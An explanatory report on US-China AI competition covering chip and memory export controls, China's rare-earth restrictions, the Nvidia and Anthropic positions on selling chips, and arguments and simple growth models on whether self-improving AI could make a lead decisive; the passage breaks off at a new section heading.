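# Does AI competition between countries have an endpoint, and does restricting a rival's chips and researchers help?

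## What are the United States and China competing for, and what does each restrict?

The United States and China are the two countries whose companies build frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Their governments compete over who develops those models first, who uses them most widely and whose technology other countries adopt. Since 2022 the US government has also tried to slow China down, mainly by restricting exports of the chips that AI needs. China restricts some purchases of those chips and controls exports of metals that American manufacturers need.

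Leaders in Washington and Beijing regard AI and advanced semiconductors as critical to economic competitiveness, national security and global leadership, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). People in the industry divide the competition in different ways. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, lists four fronts: building the most capable models, adopting AI at home, supplying it to the rest of the world, and staying politically stable while the economy changes. Anthropic puts the models first because it expects them to drive most of the other fronts. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 (*Jensen Huang*) that AI runs on a stack of layers, with energy at the bottom, then chips, software and models,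 and applications at the top. In his view the applications matter most, because the society that uses AI most will gain most from it.

Part of the concern is military. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model earlier, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had made those repairs.

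### What goes into a frontier model

A model of this sort is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, a company feeds it enormous amounts of text, code and images in batches, and software adjusts the numbers after each batch to improve the model's predictions. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the software adjusts the numbers to make the steps that led to good answers more likely. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers. AI chips do this faster than ordinary processors because they carry out thousands of multiplications at once. Compute, the computing power available for training, depends on how many AI chips a company has, how good they are and how long it runs them.

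For more than a decade, models have improved predictably as developers added compute and data, a pattern known as scaling laws. Anthropic credits extra compute with most of the gains so far. Researchers' methods determine how much ability a company gets from each unit of compute. One such method, the mixture of experts, saves arithmetic by using only part of a model for each piece of text. Huang credits algorithms of this kind, more than hardware, with most of AI's advances. The contributions of compute and research are hard to separate because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which require compute.

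Energy can partly make up for weaker chips. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, so a country with cheap, plentiful power can run more of them, if it can get enough. Money pays for everything else, including researchers. Anthropic says Chinese companies have the talent, data and energy but are short of chips and capital.

Models also need compute after training. Running a finished model for users, called inference, takes new computation for every word it writes. The supply of chips therefore limits how many people can use the model at once, or how many automated copies of it can work at the same time. Patel said, for example, that a million copies of a model that can break into computers are much more dangerous than a thousand.

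An AI chip's performance depends on memory as well as raw speed. The chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory repeatedly, and it sits idle if they arrive slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the processor, is designed to prevent these delays.

### Who controls the chip supply chain

Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips but does not manufacture them. According to Patel, Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, which makes the processors and packages them with HBM from other suppliers. A contractor in Taiwan then assembles the packages into racks.

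TSMC makes the processors with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon. Finer patterns fit more computing into the same area and power. The industry names each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres, and smaller numbers are newer, as with 3nm and 7nm. The most advanced nodes depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML is not allowed to sell them to China, where factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

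| Step | Who leads | Where China stands |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD; Google and Amazon design their own chips (all US) | Huawei, with its Ascend line, and Cambricon |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of EUV machines | No access to EUV; relies on DUV |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC, at roughly the 7nm node by Patel's account |
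| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Makes the older HBM2 and has announced HBM3 |
| Finished chips and servers | Nvidia and its assemblers in Taiwan | Buys under licence; smugglers bring in others |
| Rented compute | Cloud companies and data centres worldwide | Its companies rent from data centres in Southeast Asia |

Much of the chip supply chain lies outside the United States. American officials restrict it partly through the foreign direct product rule, which requires a US licence for certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, and partly by persuading allies to adopt their own controls. *Secure Line Readout* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, names memory, packaging and processor fabrication as the three things that will decide whether China catches up in chips. It concedes that Washington has little direct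 leverage over memory and packaging, and urges Congress to concentrate on fabrication.

### American controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American export controls, which either forbid a sale or require a licence for it. In October 2022 it introduced the first rule aimed at AI chips for China. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, set out the measure behind it, total processing performance (TPP):

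TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by b keeps the scores comparable. Nvidia's H200, for example, performs about 990 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of roughly 15,800.

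The 2022 rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. It stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia brought out the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, which were basically the same chips with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed test and added one based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. The new rule covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, was weak enough to stay within the new limits.

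In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM. Del Sozzo and colleagues read the restrictions as generally still allowing suppliers to export HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, but covering the faster generations that followed. The memory rule applies to HBM as a separate component, and a processor packaged with its memory falls under the chip rules.

The Biden administration then tried to control the world market for AI chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms, and would have controlled the export of some models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Industry and allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but most of the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote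 Access*, 2026).

Meanwhile, Washington loosened its policy on finished chips. By August 2025 it had allowed Nvidia and AMD to resume selling weaker chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported. On 8 December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) called Nvidia's second-best AI chip. A January 2026 rule put this into effect by having BIS judge each licence application for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips on its merits, instead of presuming it would refuse.

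According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), applicants must show that the sale will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the product. The easing applies only to exports from the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States before they go to China, and the government collects its share through a 25% tariff on entry.

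The change greatly narrowed the gap in TPP between the best chip on sale in the United States, Nvidia's B300, and the best chip Nvidia could export to restricted countries. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300 was 23.6 times as powerful by this measure as the H20, the previous best export, but 3.54 times as powerful as the H200. The original 2022 thresholds would have allowed the same 3.54 ratio. These figures compare single chips, and a country's total compute also depends on how many it can buy.

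Under the latest tightening of US controls, exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) described the aim as bringing remote access, which means renting chips abroad over the internet, into line with the controls on shipping them. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It also required licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS saw a risk that they would be diverted to China, but it made an exception for qualifying American companies.

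### What China restricts

China began trying to do without foreign chips before the American controls. The government issued a national semiconductor policy in 2014 and has since put tens of billions of dollars into chips and AI. In 2025 it also began steering its companies away from American products that Washington was willing to sell. That August, officials urged them to avoid the H20. After the January 2026 easing, Chinese customs agents were told that the H200 was not permitted, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted*. Some technology companies heard that they could buy it only in special circumstances, such as research with universities.

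In August 2026, China slightly eased its restrictions on H200 imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. The chips needed permission from both governments. The United States had licensed each company to buy up to about 100,000, but China required them to keep most of that allowance outside the mainland.

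By November about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had stopped. She gave no reason and did not say whether they would resume.

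China also restricts exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in powerful magnets and many other products. It mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025 its exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of these elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in magnets for electric vehicles and missiles. In October 2025 Beijing added five more elements and claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips.

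After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, China suspended the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension, but only to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The April licensing system remained in force throughout.

In 2024, China also generally banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. It has now extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. A separate ban on sales to the American military remains. Both governments also limit the movement of some researchers and engineers.

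### The two main positions

Huang made the case for selling chips to China in his interview with Patel. He argued that China already has enough compute to train dangerous models, because it makes chips in large numbers and has the electricity to make up for weaker chips by running more of them. It also has, by his estimate, half of the world's AI researchers. In his view, a ban cannot keep China from powerful AI, and it gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers the world's second-largest computing market, where they can grow and build up their own software. Huang fears that openly available Chinese models will eventually run best on Chinese chips, and that other countries will then buy those chips. He did not want to sell China everything, and said American companies should get the best chips first and in the greatest numbers. He also wanted American and Chinese researchers to discuss what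 nobody should use AI for. Nvidia has a financial interest in this position, since it once had a very large share of the Chinese market and has lost most of it. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation in November 2026, but his remains the fullest statement of the case for selling.

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues for tighter controls. It says Chinese companies mainly lack compute, and have stayed close to the frontier by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and using distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic says that if the United States and its allies closed those routes, they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It expects such a lead to be self-reinforcing, because more compute allows more experiments and AI increasingly helps build its successors. The company wants democracies to use that time to set the rules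 for AI, and it fears that the Chinese government would use the strongest models for repression at home and military advantage abroad. It also thinks safety talks with China would go better from a position of strength. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these measures because they would hold back its Chinese competitors, some of which offer cheaper models.

Neither company's argument is wrong just because the company has an interest in it. Both want the United States to stay ahead and to export its AI technology, and both favour talks with Chinese researchers. They disagree about how much more China could do with additional American chips, given what it can make itself. They also focus on different periods, with Anthropic concerned about the years up to 2028. When Patel pressed Huang on the danger of the next few years, Huang asked which years he meant, and warned of a later time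 when the United States would want to sell its technology in India, Africa and the Middle East and find Chinese systems already there.

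## Why do many analysts say AI competition has no finish line?

Huang and Anthropic disagree about how to keep the United States ahead. The White House has gone further and described AI as a race that one side will win. In July 2025 it published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race", with more than 90 policy actions. In the plan's opening lines, reprinted by Asia Times, officials predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They compared the effort to the space race and said the United States and its allies must win this one too.

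The space race had a goal that everyone could recognise. American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969 and Soviet ones never did. Many analysts doubt that AI has any equivalent. Part of the difficulty is that people who talk about winning can have at least four outcomes in mind:

- A country reaches a technical threshold first, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches the smartest humans at most kinds of mental work.
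- A country gets ahead and stays ahead for good.
- A country's companies lock in the world's markets and technical standards, so that nobody can dislodge them.
- A country subdues its rival, so that the rival can no longer compete.

A technical threshold would matter most if AI that reached it could improve itself too fast for rivals to keep up, which might also make a lead permanent. Most arguments against a finish line are about competition without such rapid self-improvement, where countries gain ground through ordinary research, manufacturing and sales.

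Even the space race is a weaker precedent than the White House suggested, because the United States clearly won it but gained no lasting control of space. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* recounts that the Soviet Union put the first person in space, the United States reached the Moon, and both then retreated from further human exploration for decades.

### Can a country win the military competition?

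In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make one of the fullest cases against a finish line. They argue that military AI has no final stage, that knowledge about AI leaks to rivals, and that AI products do little to tie customers to the market leader.

On the military side, Arbel and Tokson describe a steady accumulation of dangerous capabilities. An army can use AI to choose targets, coordinate drones or break into computers, and it can keep improving at all of these. A country that makes an advance has an advantage only until its rivals match it. Long before computers, weapons spread this way to any country with the means to build them. Arbel and Tokson expect AI to spread faster because digital technology is easier to copy.

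The atomic bomb fits their account. The United States had it in 1945, the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and Axios describes what followed as a "decades-long stalemate". Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, draws the same comparison in a passage published by the Lowy Institute. Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones build superintelligence, and doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on it unless the initial advantage were immediately decisive.

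Arbel and Tokson do allow for one kind of lasting victory: permanently disabling the competitor. The winner would have to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research and keep watch afterwards, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission. They consider such a victory a moral and geopolitical catastrophe, and they think officials who talk about winning should say openly whether this is what they mean.

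Few analysts say that AI competition has no finish line, but one view of American aims implies it. In the podcast *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, told Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment that both parties in Washington agree the United States must compete with China but have not agreed on an end state. Some, such as the former White House official Matt Pottinger, want roughly what the United States wanted in the Cold War, which was to contain the communist rival and wait for it to collapse. Kahl thinks that is infeasible and probably reckless, since China has about a fifth of humanity and an extraordinarily competent government. He would rather the United States protect its security and prosperity on the assumption that China will still be there. That aim would require the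 United States to keep competing indefinitely.

A temporary military lead can still do harm. Anthropic expects that a government which controls a new model could deploy its abilities within weeks. If a war or a wave of break-ins happened during a lead of a few months, the damage could last long after the lead ended.

### How fast does knowledge leak?

Many analysts say nobody can stay ahead for good, mainly because advances leak to rivals. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Companies also learn from each other's released models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built smaller versions of its R1 model on top of Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. Rivals can also train their models on the outputs of each other's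 models (distillation), hire each other's researchers or steal files.

Arbel and Tokson take their main example from reasoning models. Earlier language models began answering at once, while a reasoning model first works through the problem at length, which uses more compute on each question. Researchers had long speculated that this extra computation would bring new abilities, but they did not know whether the approach would work at scale. OpenAI showed that it did in September 2024, when it released o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, but competitors now knew the approach was worth the money and moved their efforts to it. Four months later, DeepSeek had mastered the same approach and released R1.

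Most of what leaked here was the knowledge that something could be done. A company can keep its code and training methods secret, but it can't hide that a product works while selling it. Arbel and Tokson add that o1 changed the kind of contest between the United States and China. Until then, much of the American lead had depended on chips, data and capital. Once o1 showed how much a better method could achieve, Chinese researchers could make advances of their own.

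The example is good, but it supports a weaker conclusion than they want. Four months is so short that DeepSeek had probably begun relevant work before o1 appeared, so the leak may have sped it up less than the dates suggest. DeepSeek also trained on American hardware, Nvidia H800s, as Liu and Widder (2026) point out in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*. R1 therefore shows how quickly an idea can reach a company that already has good chips, but it is little evidence of what a company without them could do.

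A country that keeps making advances can stay a few months ahead for a long time, even if its rival copies every one of them. Kahl estimated in November 2025 that the best Chinese models were about six months behind, compared with one or two years not long before. In April 2026 Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that they still trailed by several months or more (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). Arbel and Tokson say that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have comparable systems. That seems right, but China can get those systems sooner without catching up.

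American companies now share less of their best research, according to Chan, and Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have started to keep their best models to themselves. But the case of o1 suggests that secrecy has limits, since OpenAI was already secretive about it.

### Is AI more like EUV lithography or more like software?

Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson name two, EUV lithography and stealth aircraft, and call them the strongest counterexamples to their own argument. They attribute these leads to industrial capacity, enormous investment and tacit knowledge, the skills that engineers learn on the job and can't fully write down. A rival with the plans for an EUV machine would still need suppliers able to make the parts and people who knew how to assemble them. AI research, by contrast, spreads through papers, products that anyone can query, and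 researchers who change jobs.

A frontier model depends on both kinds of technology. Its algorithms are ideas, which leak, while its chips come from the same industry as the EUV machines, and the lead in making them has lasted. A spy who copied a finished model would not need to train it, but would still need chips to run it for many users. Whether the United States can stay ahead in AI therefore depends a good deal on how much of a model's ability comes from chips and how much from methods. Arbel and Tokson partly accept this, writing that policymakers may be right to seek a sustainable lead in chip design, advanced lithography, data centres and power generation.

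Even the EUV lead may not be permanent. Chan told Congress that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, although China is probably years from using one commercially. Stealth and EUV are evidence that a lead can last for decades, long enough to matter a great deal to a government, but not that the competition will end.

### Can one country lock in the market?

The White House's prediction about standards and economic benefits assumes that the leader in AI can keep its customers. Economists have two reasons for thinking so, both of which *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes and rejects. The first is that training a frontier model is expensive but answering a question with it is cheap, so the company with the most users can spread the cost of training most widely, as a railway does with the cost of its track. The second is a network effect,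 in which more users supply more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users.

Goldstein and Salib reply to the argument about data that companies now compete to build the best virtual environments in which models learn by doing, rather than to collect the most data. An environment might be a simulated computer where a model attempts a programming task and software checks the result. A company can build one without having many users. Arbel and Tokson add that many users treat models as interchangeable and switch for a lower price or more convenience, and that the leading companies change places in the rankings almost monthly. They admit there are strong arguments on both sides, and that companies may yet find ways to keep customers.

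This evidence is about companies, but the White House was talking about countries. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep overtaking one another, none of them has a monopoly, but the United States leads throughout. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better test because the lead in them has passed between countries. Meta's Llama was once the standard choice, but Chan reports that Alibaba's Qwen has since overtaken it, and that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. In 2025, Axios predicted that cultural and language differences would keep the United States and its allies from ever switching to Chinese suppliers. So far, that prediction looks too strong. However, downloads bring in little money, and American companies earn far more from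 their models, most of which they keep closed.

Customers seem to find it harder to switch chips. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, and moving to another maker's chips can mean rewriting and retesting them. Liu and Widder compared what officials and the public in both countries wrote about DeepSeek. They found that engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese discussion site, cheered the company but noted that it still depended on CUDA. If any layer of AI gives its leader a hold on world standards, it is more likely to be chips, which supports Huang's worry about which chips other countries will build on. But Huawei has made its latest Ascend chips more compatible with CUDA so that Chinese developers can switch more easily.

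### Are the two countries trying to win the same thing?

A race also requires a shared goal, and in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Kahl argues that the United States and China are not pursuing the same one. They compete to build advanced models and computing infrastructure, to get other countries to adopt their technology, and to put AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one area does not guarantee a lead in the others. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%, by his figures, yet the two countries' best models are already nearly equal at drafting text and writing routine code. Kahl thinks the most plausible result is an uneven split, with American companies ahead in the most advanced services and Chinese companies ahead in cheaper AI and in machines that use AI.

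Analysts don't agree on how many contests there are. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre list five: races to innovate, to bring AI into national security agencies, to bring it into the economy, and to shape the technology the world uses, plus a race to the bottom, which Kahl says the United States should probably avoid. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, lists two. Without an agreed way to measure who is ahead, both governments could correctly claim to be winning.

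Chan describes the Chinese side in more detail in the testimony and in an earlier commentary, *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). In Chan's account, Chinese policymakers want AI to raise output in manufacturing, health care, science and government, and are not aiming for AGI. The industry therefore works hard on efficiency. DeepSeek has redesigned the part of its models that relates each word to the others to use less computation and memory, and Moonshot AI stores one model's numbers in four bits each to lower the cost of running it. Companies give models away to win users abroad. The government also prioritizes robots. The manufacturer Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and AI for machines is a key target of a new $138 billion state investment fund. China is also trying to make its own chips.

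China's AI priorities are partly a matter of necessity. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan lists shortages of compute and capital among the reasons for China's priorities, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about reaching AGI. With more chips, some Chinese companies would probably enter the contest that American companies care about most. This weakens Kahl's point a little, because a country that runs a different race for lack of chips might change course if it could buy them.

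It is also unclear whether China leads in the contests it has chosen. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that surveys of AI use in the two countries give contradictory results, depending on who runs them and what they count. A Brookings discussion, *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* (2026), says China leads in physical AI and the United States in software. Yet Chan says that Google's Waymo and Tesla are widely regarded as leading in self-driving technology, and that American companies make some of the best models for controlling robots. China has a clearer advantage in manufacturing robots in large numbers.

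### Does it matter who invents AI first?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, draws on the history of general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving and come to be used in most parts of an economy. He argues that a country rises by adopting such a technology across its whole economy faster than others do, whoever invented it. The usual view is that a country rises by dominating the most important new industries. Ding argues that widespread adoption depends more on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each business than on having a few brilliant inventors.

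One of Ding's cases is Japan, whose companies dominated consumer electronics and other leading industries in the 1980s. Many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. By the early 1990s its output per person had reached about 85% of the American level and its total output about 71%, but it got no closer. American businesses adopted computers more widely and quickly than Japanese businesses did, helped by universities that turned out computer science graduates, and American productivity grew strongly in the 1990s.

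Other scholars tested this argument in a roundtable on the book (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, 2025). David Kang objected that Japan never had enough people to match the American economy, whereas China has four times the American population and could match it with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answered that China's economy is about 65% the size of the American one, which is lower than Japan's peak, and that China is further behind in efficiency. These figures describe China's current position, but Kang's objection was about how far China could grow, which the Japanese case can't settle.

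Daniel Drezner objected that governments learn little from the theory about what to do today, because a new technology can take a generation to pay off and people can be sure it was general-purpose only in hindsight. Ding replied that researchers can spot likely candidates early, for instance by counting how many kinds of patent mention a technology, and that the theory at least gives governments a reason not to fixate on leaks.

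If Ding is right, the first country to build a powerful AI system has not won anything final, because most of the benefit comes later and goes to whoever uses it best. But one country can still stay ahead for generations. In Ding's history, the United States overtook Britain more than a century ago, and it still has the larger economy by far. Ding expects the United States to spread AI better than China will, while others see adoption as China's strength.

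AI might also break the historical pattern. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether it is a special case, since it replaces workers and could drive its own adoption. Businesses adopted electricity and computers slowly because people had to redesign factories and offices around them. If AI systems can do much of that work, the delay will be shorter, and having the best models first will matter more than it did with earlier technologies.

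### What follows for restricting a rival?

People who agree that there is no finish line still disagree about export controls. Anthropic writes that calling the competition a race can give a false impression that one side will conclusively win. It expects a continuing contest, on all four fronts, over who shapes the rules for AI. It accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply around the world, but it still wants tighter controls. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang also told reporters in 2025 that the competition was a "long-term, infinite race" (Cove, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI*), but in May of that year he called export controls a failure (Dyos, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, 2025).

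Others take positions in between. Kahl warns that selling H200 chips to China could help its companies spread their cheaper technology abroad and build AI into more machines. Chan would keep the controls but put most of the effort into American energy, open models and research. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, and ask only that the government weigh its drawbacks as it would in any other industry.

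Analysts who agree that there is no finish line can still disagree about restrictions, because that premise changes only what a restriction has to achieve. If there were a finish line, a government could justify a restriction with almost any drawbacks by saying that it would decide the result. Without one, the restriction's benefits while it works have to outweigh its drawbacks, including the effects of the rival's response. A long contest gives China more time to build its own chips, which supports Huang's case, but it also gives a country with more compute more time to turn that advantage into better methods, which supports Anthropic's. Anthropic also believes that the next few years matter far more than later ones, but someone could agree that there is no finish line without believing this.

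Restrictions may also make the rivalry worse. Arbel and Tokson warn of a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive steps look aggressive to the other and provoke a response. Liu and Widder describe a similar loop in which officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, then point to the results as proof that the race is real. A US congressional committee looked at DeepSeek's H800s and asked whether restricted chips were also reaching China through Singapore, while Chinese state media looked at the same company and concluded that the controls had failed. They disagree about what the controls did to Chinese AI, which evidence about chips and models can help to settle, but neither view depends on whether the race has an end.

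## Could self-improving AI or a military breakthrough make a lead decisive?

The arguments that AI competition has no endpoint are weakest if AI takes over the work of improving AI, because a lead of a few months might then grow too large for any rival to close. Such a lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely.

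Bostrom thought the outcome would depend mostly on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In earlier technology races, the leader was usually ahead by a few months to a few years. If the change takes decades, several countries will go through it at the same time, but if it takes days or weeks, one project will probably finish before the next one starts.

For a lead in AI to become decisive, five things have to happen in turn:

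1. One country has better models than its rivals.
2. It uses them to speed up its own AI research more than its rivals can speed up theirs.
3. Its models pull far ahead in what they can do.
4. It turns that ability into military or political power.
5. It uses the power before a rival can copy the models, retaliate or interfere.

American models are already ahead, by several months according to Kahl's and Chan's estimates. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that such leads don't last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That warning fits how leads have behaved so far, but a gap in test scores doesn't show how many months separate two countries, or how much those months would matter if progress sped up.

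### What is a six-month lead worth?

Suppose that a follower reaches every level of ability L months after the leader, and that ability doubles every d months. At any moment, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If a country's AI models are six months ahead of its rival's and capability doubles every six months, its models are twice as capable. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable.

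AI ability has no natural unit, so its doubling time depends on the measure chosen. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, this length doubled every 7 months on METR's original estimate, but about every 3.5 months for models from 2024 onwards. With a six-month lead, a country's models could complete tasks 1.8 times as long as its rival's at the slower rate, or 3.3 times as long at the faster rate. A model that can finish a 33-hour task is much more useful than one that stops at 10 hours, but that difference is very unlikely to let a country dominate the world.

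The doubling time itself may change as AI does more of the research. A simple growth law describes the possibilities:

dA/dt = k × A^p

A is the level of ability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent p describes how strongly better AI speeds up the next improvement, after allowing for improvements getting harder to find.

| Value of p | Time each doubling takes | What a six-month lead is worth |
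|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (for example, 1/2) | Longer than the one before | Shrinks: 4 times after one year, about 1.2 times after five |
| Exactly 1 | Always the same | Stays at 2^(L/d) |
| Above 1 (for example, 2) | Shorter than the one before | Grows: 1.5 times, then 7 times, then 27 times |

In the example with p at 1/2, the leader starts from almost nothing and the follower starts six months later. With p at 2, the leader's ability in the equation reaches infinity on a definite date, and the three figures are for a year, a month and a week before that date.

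Growth in AI capability could not accelerate forever, because chips, electricity or good ideas would eventually run short and the leader would slow down. A follower that started six months behind with the same resources would then reach the same level about six months later. Even explosive growth would therefore give the leader an advantage for only about as long as the original lag. To make the advantage permanent, the leader would have to use that time to stop the follower.

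Arbel and Tokson argue that self-improvement would have to bring exponential growth to give anyone a durable lead, and they doubt it will. They point out that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that models improve by roughly equal steps each time developers multiply the compute. Their condition is slightly too weak. If the rival's lag is fixed, exponential growth only keeps the leader's advantage constant, so self-improvement would have to be faster than exponential to widen it.

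### How do leaks and shortages change the result?

So far the follower has learned nothing from the leader. Suppose instead that the leader's ability grows at a monthly rate g, that the follower's own research would give it a slower rate h, and that the follower also copies a share c of the remaining gap each month. Without copying, the leader's advantage would grow forever. With copying, it settles at

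1 + (g − h)/c

When the leader speeds up, the follower can be fewer months behind but further behind in ability. In an invented example, the leader doubles its ability every six months, while the follower, working alone, would need twelve. If the follower also closes 5% of the gap each month by copying, the leader ends up about 2.2 times as capable, or nearly seven months ahead. If the leader then speeds up to one doubling a month and nothing else changes, it ends up about 14 times as capable but less than four months ahead.

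The leader can also try to reduce the leaks. Companies have unreleased models stronger than the ones they sell, and a company that used its best model only for its own research would give rivals less to copy. When METR studied research at Anthropic in 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Rivals still learned that the research speed-up was possible, much as they had from OpenAI's o1.

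Shortages can slow the leader down even if nothing leaks, because research takes both labour, from people or models, and compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that combines the two:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research compute stays the same, multiplying research labour by ten with AI makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and multiplying it by a hundred makes progress about 12.6 times as fast. The formula may even overstate the effect of labour, since it assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing experiments without limit. Reasoning can't predict the results of some experiments, and a training run that takes a month on thousands of chips will still take a month even with a million copies of a model available to do research.

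Arbel and Tokson expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to set the final limits. They suggest that competitors may have advantages over American companies in these areas, which is plausible for China's electricity supply but much less so for its chips.

Some researchers think self-improvement could go far before these limits stopped it. In what they call a software-only singularity, AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips. Each improvement helps them find the next, and ten years of progress might fit into six months. The main disagreement between people who expect a decisive lead and people who don't is whether p can stay above 1 without more chips.

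### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

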